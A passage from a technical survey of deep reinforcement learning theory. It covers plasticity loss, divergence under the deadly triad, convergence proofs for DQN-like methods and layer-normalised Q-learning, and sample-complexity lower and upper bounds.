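They confirmed the second result by widening trained networks with copied units. The copies stayed together under ordinary gradient descent and under Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. In simple networks, one noisy update, with noise 1% as large as the gradient, was enough to start separating them. The copies also separated in vision transformers, a larger kind of image network, but not by much. They also trained four kinds of network on 40 image classification tasks, one after another. As the number of inactive or duplicated units grew, training accuracy fell, and so did the effective rank of the features, a measure of how many independent directions they use.

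Normalisation layers, which keep the inputs to units within a moderate range, slowed this decline but could not separate units that were already identical. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. Units in real networks are also more often near-copies than exact copies, and Joudaki and colleagues report that the traps are often unstable. The proofs show how a damaged network can stay damaged, but they do not establish how often this limits an agent.

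Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, study agents that store their experience in a memory, as DQN does. They add a cause that could slow learning even in a network with no damaged units. After k episodes, the latest one makes up only 1/k of the memory. Suppose the network fitted the earlier data and targets as well as it could, so that their gradient is zero. The gradient at the start of round k is then

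$$g_k = \frac{1}{k}\,g_{\text{new}} + g_{\text{drift}}$$

where g_new comes from the new episode and g_drift from the movement of the targets. At the last step of an episode there is no later prediction to bootstrap from, so the drift term vanishes and the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/k. After 1,000 episodes, new experience contributes a thousandth of its full effect.

At earlier steps the drift term remains, and the theorem does not specify its size. The calculation also assumes that the memory keeps all past experience. DQN's memory has a fixed size, so the share of new experience stops falling once the memory is full. A small gradient may also occur simply because the old solution already fits nearly all the data.

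Wu and colleagues' remedy is to draw recent transitions more often. Each transition's weight falls linearly with age until it reaches a minimum. They tested this on simulated robots and three Atari games with three algorithms that use a memory: Double DQN, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC). The last two are designed for continuous movements. Average scores, excluding the best and worst quarters of runs, rose by 13.7% to 30.1%. In a test with a running humanoid, giving old transitions more weight instead lowered both the gradients and the score.

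These results show that recent data helps, but there may be a second reason why. Wu and colleagues also prove that an agent's shortfall depends on its errors along the paths that its current policy and the best policy take. Old transitions may lie on neither path, so favouring recent ones could help simply by training the agent on situations it now encounters.

### Disagreements about the cause

Wu and colleagues also discuss the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of the inner products of the gradients for every pair of inputs. These are the same products that Bengio and colleagues use to measure interference. If the kernel has low rank, gradient descent can change the network's predictions only in certain combinations. A wide network with random weights almost certainly has full rank, but a network that continues from an earlier task may not. Wu and colleagues do not prove that the rank collapses,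 and their main experiments measure gradients instead.

A network may be unable to learn a new task even if its features have full or nearly full rank. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) construct a network whose output weights are all zero and whose features have rank n − 2 on n inputs. With 100 inputs, standard measures give both the features and the kernel a rank of 98. But the new task's labels lie entirely in one of the two missing directions, so the gradient is zero and the network never improves, whatever the learning rate. A sufficiently wide random network would, with high probability, remove nearly all of the error in one step. The example is artificial, but it shows that no measure that ignores the new task's labels can guarantee that a network will learn it. Low rank may still be a common symptom of difficulty in learning.

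Wang and colleagues propose measuring a network's ability to learn a new task by multiplying the strength of the gradient on that task by the gradient's reliability across batches of data. On two standard supervised tests, this measure ordered partly trained networks by their ability to learn, and did so more accurately than rank did.

Another disagreement is about timing. Wu and colleagues report that their method helps mainly in the middle and later stages of training, as a gradient that shrinks with 1/k would suggest. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, find that plasticity falls most in the early stages. They trained SAC agents on three simulated robot tasks, with random noise added to the observations or the actions, and tested the networks along the way. Each test added random offsets to the network's current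 predictions, trained it on the result and recorded

$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

where L is the error on the test. Wu and colleagues instead counted how many units receive very little gradient, so the two groups may have measured different things.

Bordne and Biedenkapp also compared remedies, including having some agents discard all their weights every 200,000 steps and relearn from the stored experience. These resets improved the final score on the two harder tasks but made no difference on the easiest. Averaged over the tasks, their advantage grew with the noise in the observations. Adding layer normalisation to the resets made results worse at every level of observation noise, although each remedy is supposed to preserve plasticity. In the hardest settings, agents failed mainly because of runaway value estimates, which neither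 a count of inactive units nor the age of the data would reveal.

### Fitting new data and generalising

These tests measure whether a network can reduce its error on new training data, but a network that can do this may still do poorly on data it has not trained on. The agents that memorised mazes with randomly flipped rewards, described earlier, easily fitted their training levels but failed on new ones.

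Plasticity and generalisation can conflict. A network that can change its prediction for each state independently is as plastic as possible, but it is also close to a lookup table, which cannot generalise. Lyle and colleagues treat a high update rank as a sign of memorisation, while research on plasticity usually treats a high kernel rank as healthy. For small steps of ordinary gradient descent, the two ranks measure nearly the same thing. Joudaki and colleagues describe how compressing features into a few directions helps a network generalise on a fixed set of data but also leads it towards duplicated units.

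Each remedy therefore needs to be tested for each purpose. Wu and colleagues, and Bordne and Biedenkapp, scored their agents on the tasks they had trained on, so their results do not show whether resets or recent data improve play on new levels. Distillation and separate networks did improve play on new levels in several Procgen games, but those experiments did not test whether the resulting networks could keep learning. The plasticity results also come from supervised tasks or from algorithms that store old experience. PPO discards each batch after a few passes, so the 1/k argument does not apply to it, although its data and value targets also change.

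## When is learning with a neural network guaranteed to be stable?

A network that learns from its own predictions may memorise states or lose plasticity. Its value estimates can also grow without limit, which can't happen with a table of values. There are also stability proofs for neural networks, but they cover algorithms that differ from DQN in important ways.

### Why the proof for tables fails for networks

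Let T be the operation that replaces every Q-value with its expected target from the Bellman equation. Suppose two tables differ by at most 10 in any entry. Their targets contain the same rewards, and γ multiplies everything else, so the targets differ by at most 10γ. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, write this property as

$$\|TQ - TQ'\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|Q - Q'\|_\infty$$

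where the double bars stand for the largest difference in any entry. T leaves the best policy's values Q\* unchanged, so applying it to any other table multiplies the largest error by γ or less. If γ is 0.99, about 460 rounds cut the error to 1% of its starting size, whatever the game.

Q-learning approximates T by updating one entry at a time from a single sampled transition, with shrinking step sizes to average out the noise. Many early proofs assume that each entry's step size depends on how often the agent has visited it, but practitioners rarely set step sizes this way. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves convergence to Q\* with step sizes that depend only on time, for an agent whose behaviour changes with its estimates.

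A network cannot set each value independently, so training fits it to the targets as closely as possible, usually by minimising the average squared error over the data. This fitting can increase the largest error by more than γ shrinks it, and then the argument that works for tables no longer applies.

### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a very small example of this in 1997. In a simple version, the first state always leads to the second, the second always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The true values are therefore zero. The agent predicts w for the first state and 2w for the second, so it has a single weight to learn, and w = 0 is exactly right. A TD update of the first state, with step size α, gives

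$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \left(1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\right)w$$

If γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and 50 updates make it about a hundred times larger. The prediction moves towards its target, but the target depends on the same weight and moves away almost twice as fast. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the correct answer in such a case a repelling equilibrium, because the weight stays at zero if it starts exactly there but otherwise moves further from zero with each update.

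Updates of the second state shrink w, but only slightly. The prediction there is 2w and the target is 1.98w, so each update multiplies w by 0.996, and undoing one update of the first state takes 24 of them. An agent that learns from its own long visits to the second state makes many more than 24 for each update of the first, so w shrinks to zero. If both states are updated equally often, w grows.

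The growth requires three conditions, which Sutton and Barto named the "deadly triad". The first is function approximation, because a table would store the two values separately. The second is bootstrapping, because training on the actual return, which is zero, would multiply w by 0.9 at each update. The third is off-policy data, which has a different mix of states and actions from the one the policy being evaluated would produce. DQN meets all three conditions, since it trains a network on one-step targets using stored data from earlier play.

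DQN's target network, the older copy of the weights that supplies the targets, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the copy has weight w⁻ and the agent, counting errors in both states equally, minimises (w − 1.98w⁻)² + (2w − 1.98w⁻)² before copying again. This gives w = 1.188w⁻, so the weight still grows by about 19% with every copy. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, likewise note that a target network slows the divergence in this example without stopping it. They also found that adding one more adjustable weight can stop it. When they predicted w(1 + u) and w(2 + u) and trained both w and u, the values first rose sharply and then settled at zero.

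### What holds for linear predictions

Baird's 1995 counterexample is a larger case of the same kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as five outer states that all lead to one inner state, with the learner updating all six equally often. The predictions are linear (weighted sums of fixed features), and the weights grow without bound. The survey contrasts this with TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program that also bootstrapped and used function approximation, but learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating.

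With nonlinear predictions, TD learning can diverge even on on-policy data, so the survey's claim that any two parts of the triad are safe together is too strong for neural networks. *Learning to Play* notes that, according to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's results, two of the three may be enough to cause instability.

Older guarantees for linear Q-learning restrict how the agent behaves. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026), which first appeared in 2008, proves convergence for a fixed behaviour policy under conditions that Liu and colleagues consider strong. In essence, for every possible setting of the weights, the squared predicted value of the agent's actions must, on average, exceed γ² times that of the highest-valued actions. If γ is 0.99, it must be more than 98% as large. A fixed policy that explores will rarely satisfy this.

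Liu and colleagues avoid the restriction by having the agent choose actions based on its current estimates, mostly favouring those with high predicted values but always exploring a little. They prove that the average squared size of the weights then shrinks to within a fixed bound, even without a target network or replay memory. The bound depends on the rewards, features and discount factor. The weights may never settle within it, and the values they predict may be inaccurate.

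Their agent's weights also stayed bounded over 1,500 steps of Baird's example. But in the version they describe, every action leads to the same state, so an agent that gathers its own data would spend nearly all its time there. That looks like an easier test than Baird's, which updates all states equally.

### What the proofs for neural networks assume

Fan and colleagues simplify DQN to fitted Q-iteration. Each round holds the target network fixed, draws n new transitions and finds the network that best fits the targets. With the target network fixed, this is an ordinary supervised problem, and a perfect solution would apply T exactly once. After K rounds, the average shortfall of the resulting policy is at most

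$$\text{statistical error} + \frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The statistical error depends on n, and the other term shrinks with every round. If γ is 0.99, that term starts at about 40,000 times R_max. No policy can fall short by more than 200 times R_max, so the bound is uninformative for the first 530 or so rounds.

The proof assumes that transitions are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which covers whatever any policy could reach. It also assumes that the networks are sparse, with most weights at zero, and that each round finds the best of them. Finally, the networks must be able to represent, at least approximately, the result of applying T to any network in the class. The two-state example fails this last condition because T produces two equal values, while the predictions w and 2w are equal only when w is zero.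 Fan and colleagues show that the condition holds if rewards and transitions vary smoothly enough with the state.

In *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) remove two of the conditions. Their networks need not be sparse, and successive transitions may depend on each other if the dependence fades exponentially with time. This slows the guaranteed rate of learning. They also measured the dependence in three simple tasks and found that drawing batches from a memory reduced but did not eliminate it. Their theorem still assumes that one unchanging policy gathered the data. It also requires that each batch contain no duplicates and keep its transitions in their original order, whereas DQN samples at random and can draw the same transition twice.

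Other proofs use very wide networks. In a wide enough network, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so the predictions stay close to a linear function of the changes:

$$Q(x;\theta) \approx Q(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta Q(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ stands for the random starting weights. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* that TD learning with such a network reaches the lowest achievable value of a standard error measure when it evaluates a fixed policy. They extend the result to Q-learning, but according to Liu and colleagues' comparison of proofs, this also requires independent samples, limits on the weights and a behaviour policy that is already close to optimal. The approximation also keeps the features close to their random start, but in DQN they do change, as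 the rising update rank in Lyle and colleagues' experiments showed.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a result closer to DQN, by Shuai Zhang and colleagues (2023). The result covers gradient descent, a replay memory and random exploration that changes over time. Its most notable condition is that some setting of the network's weights represents the true Q-function exactly.

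Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, studies a related method, which learns the value of each state and uses a predictive model to choose actions. Episodes have at most H steps. The framework bounds the policy's shortfall by six errors, which come from:

- fitting the network
- reusing old transitions
- constructing the targets
- replaying data from older policies
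- choosing actions with imperfect scores
- exploring

Only errors from the last H − 1 rounds count, because each target extends one step further ahead and no episode lasts longer than H steps. The exploration error remains even with unlimited data, because the targets average over the actions the agent took, including random ones, whereas T uses the best action.

Kolomeytsev proves that the expected shortfall goes to zero for a version that can reset a simulator to chosen starting states and knows the exact score of every action. For the version people run, with a replay memory and gradient descent, the theorem shows that the shortfall shrinks if all six errors shrink, but does not establish whether they do.

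| Assumption | Where it appears | What DQN does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent transitions from a fixed distribution | Fan and colleagues | Redraws from its own recent play, which changes as it learns |
| Data that cover whatever any policy could reach | Fan and colleagues; Halgryn and colleagues | Stores only what its past policies reached |
| The best-fitting network in every round | Fan and colleagues | Takes a limited number of gradient steps, 625 in van Hasselt and colleagues' version |
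| Weights that stay near their starting values | Proofs for very wide networks | Learns new features |
| A network that can represent the true Q-function | Shuai Zhang and colleagues | Nobody knows whether this holds for a given game |
| Resets to chosen states and exact action scores | Kolomeytsev's full guarantee | Plays on from wherever it is, without a model |

### How often values run away in practice

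DQN violates many of these conditions, which suggests it might diverge often. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this with 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, running each combination three times for about 20 million frames. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. They called any larger estimate "soft divergence".

None of the more than 57,000 runs diverged without limit, meaning that no estimate became too large for the computer to represent. Soft divergence was common, however, and occurred in 61% of the runs in which the network supplied its own targets with no separate copy. Estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100, as in the two-state example with the extra weight.

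The causes of soft divergence mostly matched the theory. Without a separate copy of the network, 94% of runs soft-diverged when they bootstrapped after one step, but 21% did when they bootstrapped after ten steps of real rewards. Replaying surprising transitions more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%.

Network size was an exception. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but small networks diverged in 53% of runs and larger ones in 67%. Larger networks still played better. Target networks and double Q-learning both reduced divergence considerably. Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it, which reduces the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of noisy values. With both methods, soft divergence occurred in about 10% of runs.

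Variants with unrealistic value estimates usually played worse, although some played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The optimiser may partly explain why growth was not unlimited. Adam rescales its steps so that no weight can move far in one update, whereas in the two-state example the steps grow with w.

Harmful inflation can also stay below the threshold. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that starts with a rewarded action. The network generalises the action's higher value to the next, similar-looking screen, so the same action looks best there too, which raises the target again. In an idealised case the value climbs to r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, however little the action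 is really worth. As evidence, the paper reports that in the game Alien, the action with the highest estimated value on the next screen matched the previous action unusually often. But repeating a move is often correct when walking down a corridor, so this does not prove that the loop caused the repetition.

### Changing the algorithm to fit the theory

Murphy traces divergence to the lack of a fixed objective, so one remedy is to supply an objective. Baird's residual-gradient method reduces the squared difference between prediction and target by adjusting both. In the two-state example, the difference is (2γ − 1)w, and the update becomes

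$$w \leftarrow \left(1 - \alpha(2\gamma-1)^2\right)w$$

With the same numbers as before, this multiplies w by 0.904, so the weight shrinks to zero.

The drawback appears when the next state is random. Fan and colleagues show that the expected squared difference then equals the error we want to reduce plus the variance of the target. If the target changes with the weights, the method can lower this total by making the values of possible next states more similar, whether or not their true values are similar. The method therefore converges, but in general to a different answer.

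Gradient-TD methods, which Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei introduced in 2008, avoid this bias by learning a second set of weights that estimates the average error. They converge with linear predictions and off-policy data. Van Hasselt and colleagues wrote that such solutions had mostly not been extended to nonlinear networks and that few practitioners had adopted them.

A second approach keeps the TD update but controls its side effects. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a linear form of Q-learning that combines a target network with a cap on the predicted values. This makes it provably stable, though some approximation error remains. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Achiam, Knight and Abbeel asked when a small update of a deep Q-network shrinks the largest error, as T does for a table. They used the answer to design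 an algorithm that needs no target networks and performed close to or better than the best methods of the time on simulated robots.

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, obtain stability from layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to have an average of zero and a limited overall size. They split the condition for stability into two parts, one for off-policy data and one for the network's nonlinearity. The nonlinear part shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. For the last layer's weights, the off-policy part requires

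$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[ab] - \mathbb{E}[b^2] < 0$$

where b is the effect of a small change in the weights on the current prediction and a is its effect on the next one. In the two-state example, a = 2 and b = 1 when the agent updates only the first state, so the left side is 0.98 and the condition fails.

Completing the square shows that γab − b² is never more than (γa/2)². Normalised features have a length of at most 1. If the last layer's activation function does not stretch them, a change of size 1 in that layer's weights makes a² at most 1, so γab − b² is at most about 0.245, whatever the data. A mild penalty on large weights (ℓ² regularisation) is enough to make the expression negative. Gallici and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, every network above some finite width satisfies the full condition. Convergence also requires shrinking step sizes, smooth activation functions, bounded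 weights and a fixed distribution of data.

Taken literally, this guarantee has little practical value. The penalised update also shrinks the weights of the earlier layer. If all the weights are zero, the normalised features, the predictions and their gradients are zero too, so the update leaves the weights unchanged. The stability condition allows only one such fixed point, so the theorem guarantees convergence to a network that predicts zero everywhere, whatever the rewards, as long as zero is among the permitted weights. Gallici and colleagues do warn that a strong penalty pulls solutions towards zero, and that convergence does not imply correct values.

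The practical algorithm, PQN, normally omits the penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover it. PQN is Q-learning with layer normalisation, no target network and no large replay memory. Many copies of the agent play at once, and the network trains on their latest experience. On Baird's example, most of the stabilising effect came from normalisation, and a small penalty helped.

On a set of ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO and trained in 1 hour, compared with 2.5 hours for PPO. After training on 400 million frames, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex algorithm based on DQN, on the full set of 57 games, and took about a fiftieth of the time. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it reached 16.0% of the maximum score, compared with 15.3% for PPO.

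Removing layer normalisation made PQN clearly worse on Atari, which supports the idea behind the theorem. But PQN also weakens the other two parts of the triad. Its targets include several steps of real rewards, which worked much better than one-step targets, and its data come from the current policy instead of a million old transitions. PPO also trains only on recent play and, like PQN, has no convergence proof for neural networks.

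## How much experience does theory say an agent needs?

Sample complexity is the number of interactions an algorithm needs to find a policy close to the best one, which a proof of convergence alone does not give. Most results concern the worst case. An upper bound guarantees that an algorithm succeeds within a certain number of interactions on every task in a class. A lower bound shows that every algorithm needs at least a certain number on some task in the class. Theorists call learning efficient if sample complexity grows polynomially with the size of the problem, for example as its square or cube, and inefficient if it grows exponentially.

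### A combination lock

Suppose a lock takes H moves, each chosen from A actions. Only one sequence opens it and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0 and give no clue to the right one. There are A^H sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only one of them, so no algorithm can do better than trying them one by one. With two actions and 30 moves, that means about a billion sequences and half a billion attempts on average. With Atari's 18 actions, ten moves allow 3.6 trillion sequences.

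The state of this lock is the whole sequence of moves so far, so it has about as many states as sequences. When there are few states, deliberate exploration can take far fewer attempts than random moves. Suppose a correct move takes the agent to the next square in a row of 30, and a wrong move ends the episode. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a billion attempts. An agent that remembers what it has tried can repeat the moves it knows are correct, then try a new action on the first square where it doesn't know the correct move. Each failure rules out one action on one square, so the agent needs at most H(A − 1) + 1 attempts, which is 31 for H = 30 squares and A = 2 actions.

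Randomness means an agent needs more episodes to learn, but the number still grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Theorists often measure regret, the agent's total shortfall against the best policy over K episodes. For tasks with S states, A actions, H moves per episode and returns between 0 and 1, *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower bound on regret of order √(HSAK), which known algorithms match apart from logarithms and factors of H. Reaching an average shortfall of ε then takes roughly HSA/ε² episodes. With 30 moves, 31 states, two actions and a shortfall of 0.1, that is 186,000 episodes. For a console with 10³⁰⁸ possible memory settings, the formula gives far more episodes than any agent could play, so the agent has to generalise between states.

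### Good features can leave the cost exponential

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether it helps to give the agent good features at the start. Features are a list φ(s, a) of d numbers describing each state and action, such as the output of a trained network's last hidden layer. Du and colleagues assume that, for every policy π, some weighted sum of the features predicts the Q-function to within δ:

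$$\left|Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \theta^{\pi}\cdot\phi(s,a)\right| \le \delta$$

In supervised learning, the number of examples needed to fit d weights grows only polynomially with d. In reinforcement learning, Du and colleagues prove that finding a policy within 1/2 of the best return, with probability 0.9, can take a number of episodes of order

$$\min\left\{|S|,\; 2^H,\; e^{d\delta^2/16}\right\}$$

for two actions and returns between 0 and 1. The last term reaches 2^H when δ is about 3.3√(H/d), so the threshold is an error of order √(H/d). With 30 moves and an error of 0.1, about 33,000 features are enough to put the cost at around a billion episodes. With 1,000 features and the same error, the last term is less than 2 and the theorem rules nothing out.

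The proof uses the lock, drawn as a tree with a single rewarded leaf. Each state's features are a random unit vector. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and about H/δ² dimensions are enough to keep the inner product of every pair among 2^H vectors below δ. At each level of the tree, one state has an optimal value of 1 and the others have 0, so using that state's vector as the weights predicts roughly 1 for it and almost 0 for the others. Good weights therefore exist, but the features contain no information about which leaf is rewarded, so the agent must still search the leaves, even if it knows every transition in advance.

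Du and colleagues prove a similar bound for methods that learn a policy directly. In the lock, one number per move, +1 or −1, is enough to specify the right action, so the whole policy is H such numbers. An agent still needs about 2^H attempts to find them by trial and error, but it can learn them all from one expert demonstration. The policies are no harder to represent than in imitation learning, so the difficulty comes from the feedback.

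Du and colleagues call their bounds "not pathological in nature", because almost any random features produce the same difficulty. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reply that such features are uninformative even though they allow accurate approximation, and that the example violates the assumptions of earlier positive results. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) shows that an agent can learn efficiently if its goal is less ambitious. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) summarises the theory as saying that an agent with a simulator needs only polynomially many samples to find a policy within about δ√d of the best. But with d = 33,000 features and an error δ of 0.1, δ√d is 18, which guarantees nothing when no return exceeds 1. Even ignoring constant factors, the error would have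 to fall to about 0.003 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1/2.

### When the optimal values are exactly linear

Suppose the error is zero, so that some weights give Q\* exactly. If the task is fully deterministic, each episode provides an equation for the d unknown weights. The agent follows the most promising plan consistent with its equations so far. If the total reward differs from the agent's prediction, the episode adds an equation that the earlier ones didn't imply. This can happen at most d times, so the agent makes at most d mistakes.

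A little randomness breaks this guarantee. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) constructs tasks in which only the rewards at the last step are random. An agent still needs a number of samples exponential in d or H, whichever is smaller, even with a simulator that can start from any state. Each state offers exponentially many actions with nearly perpendicular features. At the last step, the best action is better than the others by an exponentially small amount, which the noise hides. This difference grows towards the first step, where a wrong choice loses much more reward.

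*TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) showed that the number of simulator queries needed can stay exponential even when the number of actions grows only as fast as the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2). If the number of actions is fixed and transitions are deterministic, a polynomial number of queries is enough, but the exponent depends on the number of actions.

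Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, removed the tiny differences by constructing tasks in which the best action is better than the second best by at least 1/24 in every state. With this gap, an agent with a simulator can learn efficiently, but one that has to play from the start still needs exponentially many samples. Every move ends the episode with probability at least one half, and the agent learns which action is best only by surviving to the last step or by luckily choosing that action from exponentially many. A simulator avoids this problem because it can start at the last step. In tasks with few states, however, a simulator barely changes the known bounds.

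An agent may also have enough data to determine a good policy but be unable to compute it in a reasonable time. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane et al., 2022) shows this for tasks with deterministic transitions, random rewards and a fixed number of actions, where the features represent both Q\* and the optimal value function V\* exactly. Polynomially many samples are enough for these tasks, but no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems widely believed to be hard.

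The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. Each state assigns true or false to the variables of a formula, each action can flip a variable, and the agent earns most by quickly reaching an assignment that satisfies the formula. An agent that learned to play well would therefore solve the puzzle. Kane, Lovett and colleagues strengthen the result in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023). Under the stronger assumption that such puzzles take exponential time, they show that learning requires computing time exponential in roughly the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller. Without noise in the rewards, time proportional to dH is enough.

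### Conditions that make learning efficient

The best-known sufficient condition is the linear MDP, where the features describe the dynamics as well as the rewards:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\mu(s')$$

The expected value of the next state is then φ(s, a) · Σ μ(s′)V(s′), which is linear in the features for any V. Every policy therefore has a linear Q-function. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) gives an algorithm that works backwards from the last step, fitting weights by least squares. It adds a bonus for features unlike those in its past data, which extends bonuses based on visit counts to states the algorithm has never seen.

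Its regret is of order √(d³H⁴K), which *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) improves to d√(H³K). With ten features and 30 steps per episode, reducing the average shortfall to 3 out of a possible 30 takes about 90 million episodes under the first bound and 300,000 under the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

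This assumption is very strong, however. In a deterministic game, each action leads to exactly one next state. Representing all these transitions exactly takes at least as many features as there are possible next states, so the guarantee is no better than one for a table.

Linear Bellman completeness is a weaker condition. It requires that applying the Bellman update T to any linear function of the features gives another linear function of the features. Fan and colleagues' proof for neural networks required the counterpart of this condition for networks. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) points out that adding features can violate the condition, because T must then also map the newly available functions to functions in the class. A larger network may therefore approximate Q\* better without coming any closer to satisfying the condition.

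Under completeness, polynomially many samples are enough, but the computation may still be hard. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) explains that the usual exploration bonuses are not linear, so adding one takes the values outside the linear class. Methods that avoid this must solve difficult optimisation problems at every step. Efficient algorithms exist for special cases, such as deterministic transitions or a fixed number of actions. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) proves that finding a good policy can be NP-hard if the features instead represent the Q-functions of only a restricted set of policies.

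Foster and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would cover all these cases. Their decision-estimation coefficient is the value of a game. The agent has a guess M̄ about its environment and chooses a probability distribution p over policies. An opponent then chooses the true environment M from a class 𝓜:

$$\text{dec}_{\kappa}(\mathcal{M},\bar M) = \min_p \max_{M\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\left[J_M(\pi_M) - J_M(\pi) - \kappa\,D_H^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\right]$$

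J_M(π) is the return of π in M, and π_M is the best policy there. D_H² measures how much the observations differ from what the guess predicts, and κ sets the weight given to that difference. A small coefficient means the agent either plays well or learns that its guess is wrong.

Suppose the guess is that none of the N possible sequences opens the lock. Every p gives some sequence a probability of at most 1/N, and if the opponent makes that sequence the code, the coefficient is at least 1 − (1 + 2κ)/N. The coefficient therefore stays close to 1 until κ is comparable to N. For a choice between A slot machines, by contrast, the coefficient falls like A/κ.

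A localised version of the coefficient gives a lower bound on regret for every class of environments. Foster and colleagues provide an algorithm whose regret nearly matches this bound if the class contains the true environment and is not too hard to estimate from data. The guarantees are generally tight only for methods that model the dynamics, which DQN and PPO do not. Choosing p may also be computationally intractable.

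### Similar environments that share a best policy

Efficient learning is also possible for some families of tasks. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Characterization for Linear Contextual MDPs*, prove polynomial bounds for contextual MDPs whose dynamics and rewards are linear in known features. Their agent observes the context of every episode and keeps learning as new contexts arrive. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, ask how similar environments must be for an agent to find one policy that does well on average in all of them.

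They begin with environments that share their states and actions. At every state and action, rewards differ by at most ξ_r, and transition probabilities by at most ξ_tr in total variation, a standard measure of distance. A classical result, the simulation lemma, then limits how much any policy's return can differ between two environments:

$$\left|J_{M_1}(\pi) - J_{M_2}(\pi)\right| \le H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

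Suppose environments differ only in their rewards, by at most 0.001 per step. Over a 30-step episode, the returns then differ by at most 0.03, and training in one environment is enough. If the rewards can differ by 1/30 per step, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing when returns lie between 0 and 1.

Weak Proximity adds the condition that one policy is nearly optimal in every environment from the starting state. Malik and colleagues prove that finding a good shared policy can still take exponentially many queries when rewards differ between environments by order 1/H. This holds even if all the environments have the same deterministic transitions and the agent has a simulator and can solve any single environment efficiently.

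The example is again a tree, in which one hidden path earns a return of 1 in every environment. Halfway down, the tree has exponentially many branches, and each branch without the hidden path contains a decoy path that also earns 1. The decoy paths differ between environments. An agent can solve one environment by picking any branch, searching a few levels for the first reward and following the rewards down, but it will almost certainly end up on a decoy path that fails in other environments.

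Under the theorem, the amount of experience needed is the smaller of A^H and 2^d, which looks too high for this example. An agent can rule out a branch with little experience by checking whether the branch's rewarded path changes between two environments. With two actions there are about 2^(H/2) branches to check, so the experience needed is still exponential, but with about half the exponent.

Strong Proximity requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every state in every environment. Malik and colleagues' algorithm relies on this condition to build a plan one action at a time. At each step it tries every action in many sampled environments, estimates the best return available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. This method fails in the tree with decoys because every branch can lead to a return of 1 in every environment, but the path to it differs between environments.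 Under Strong Proximity, the same policy comes close to the best return in every environment, so the average reflects what a single policy can achieve.

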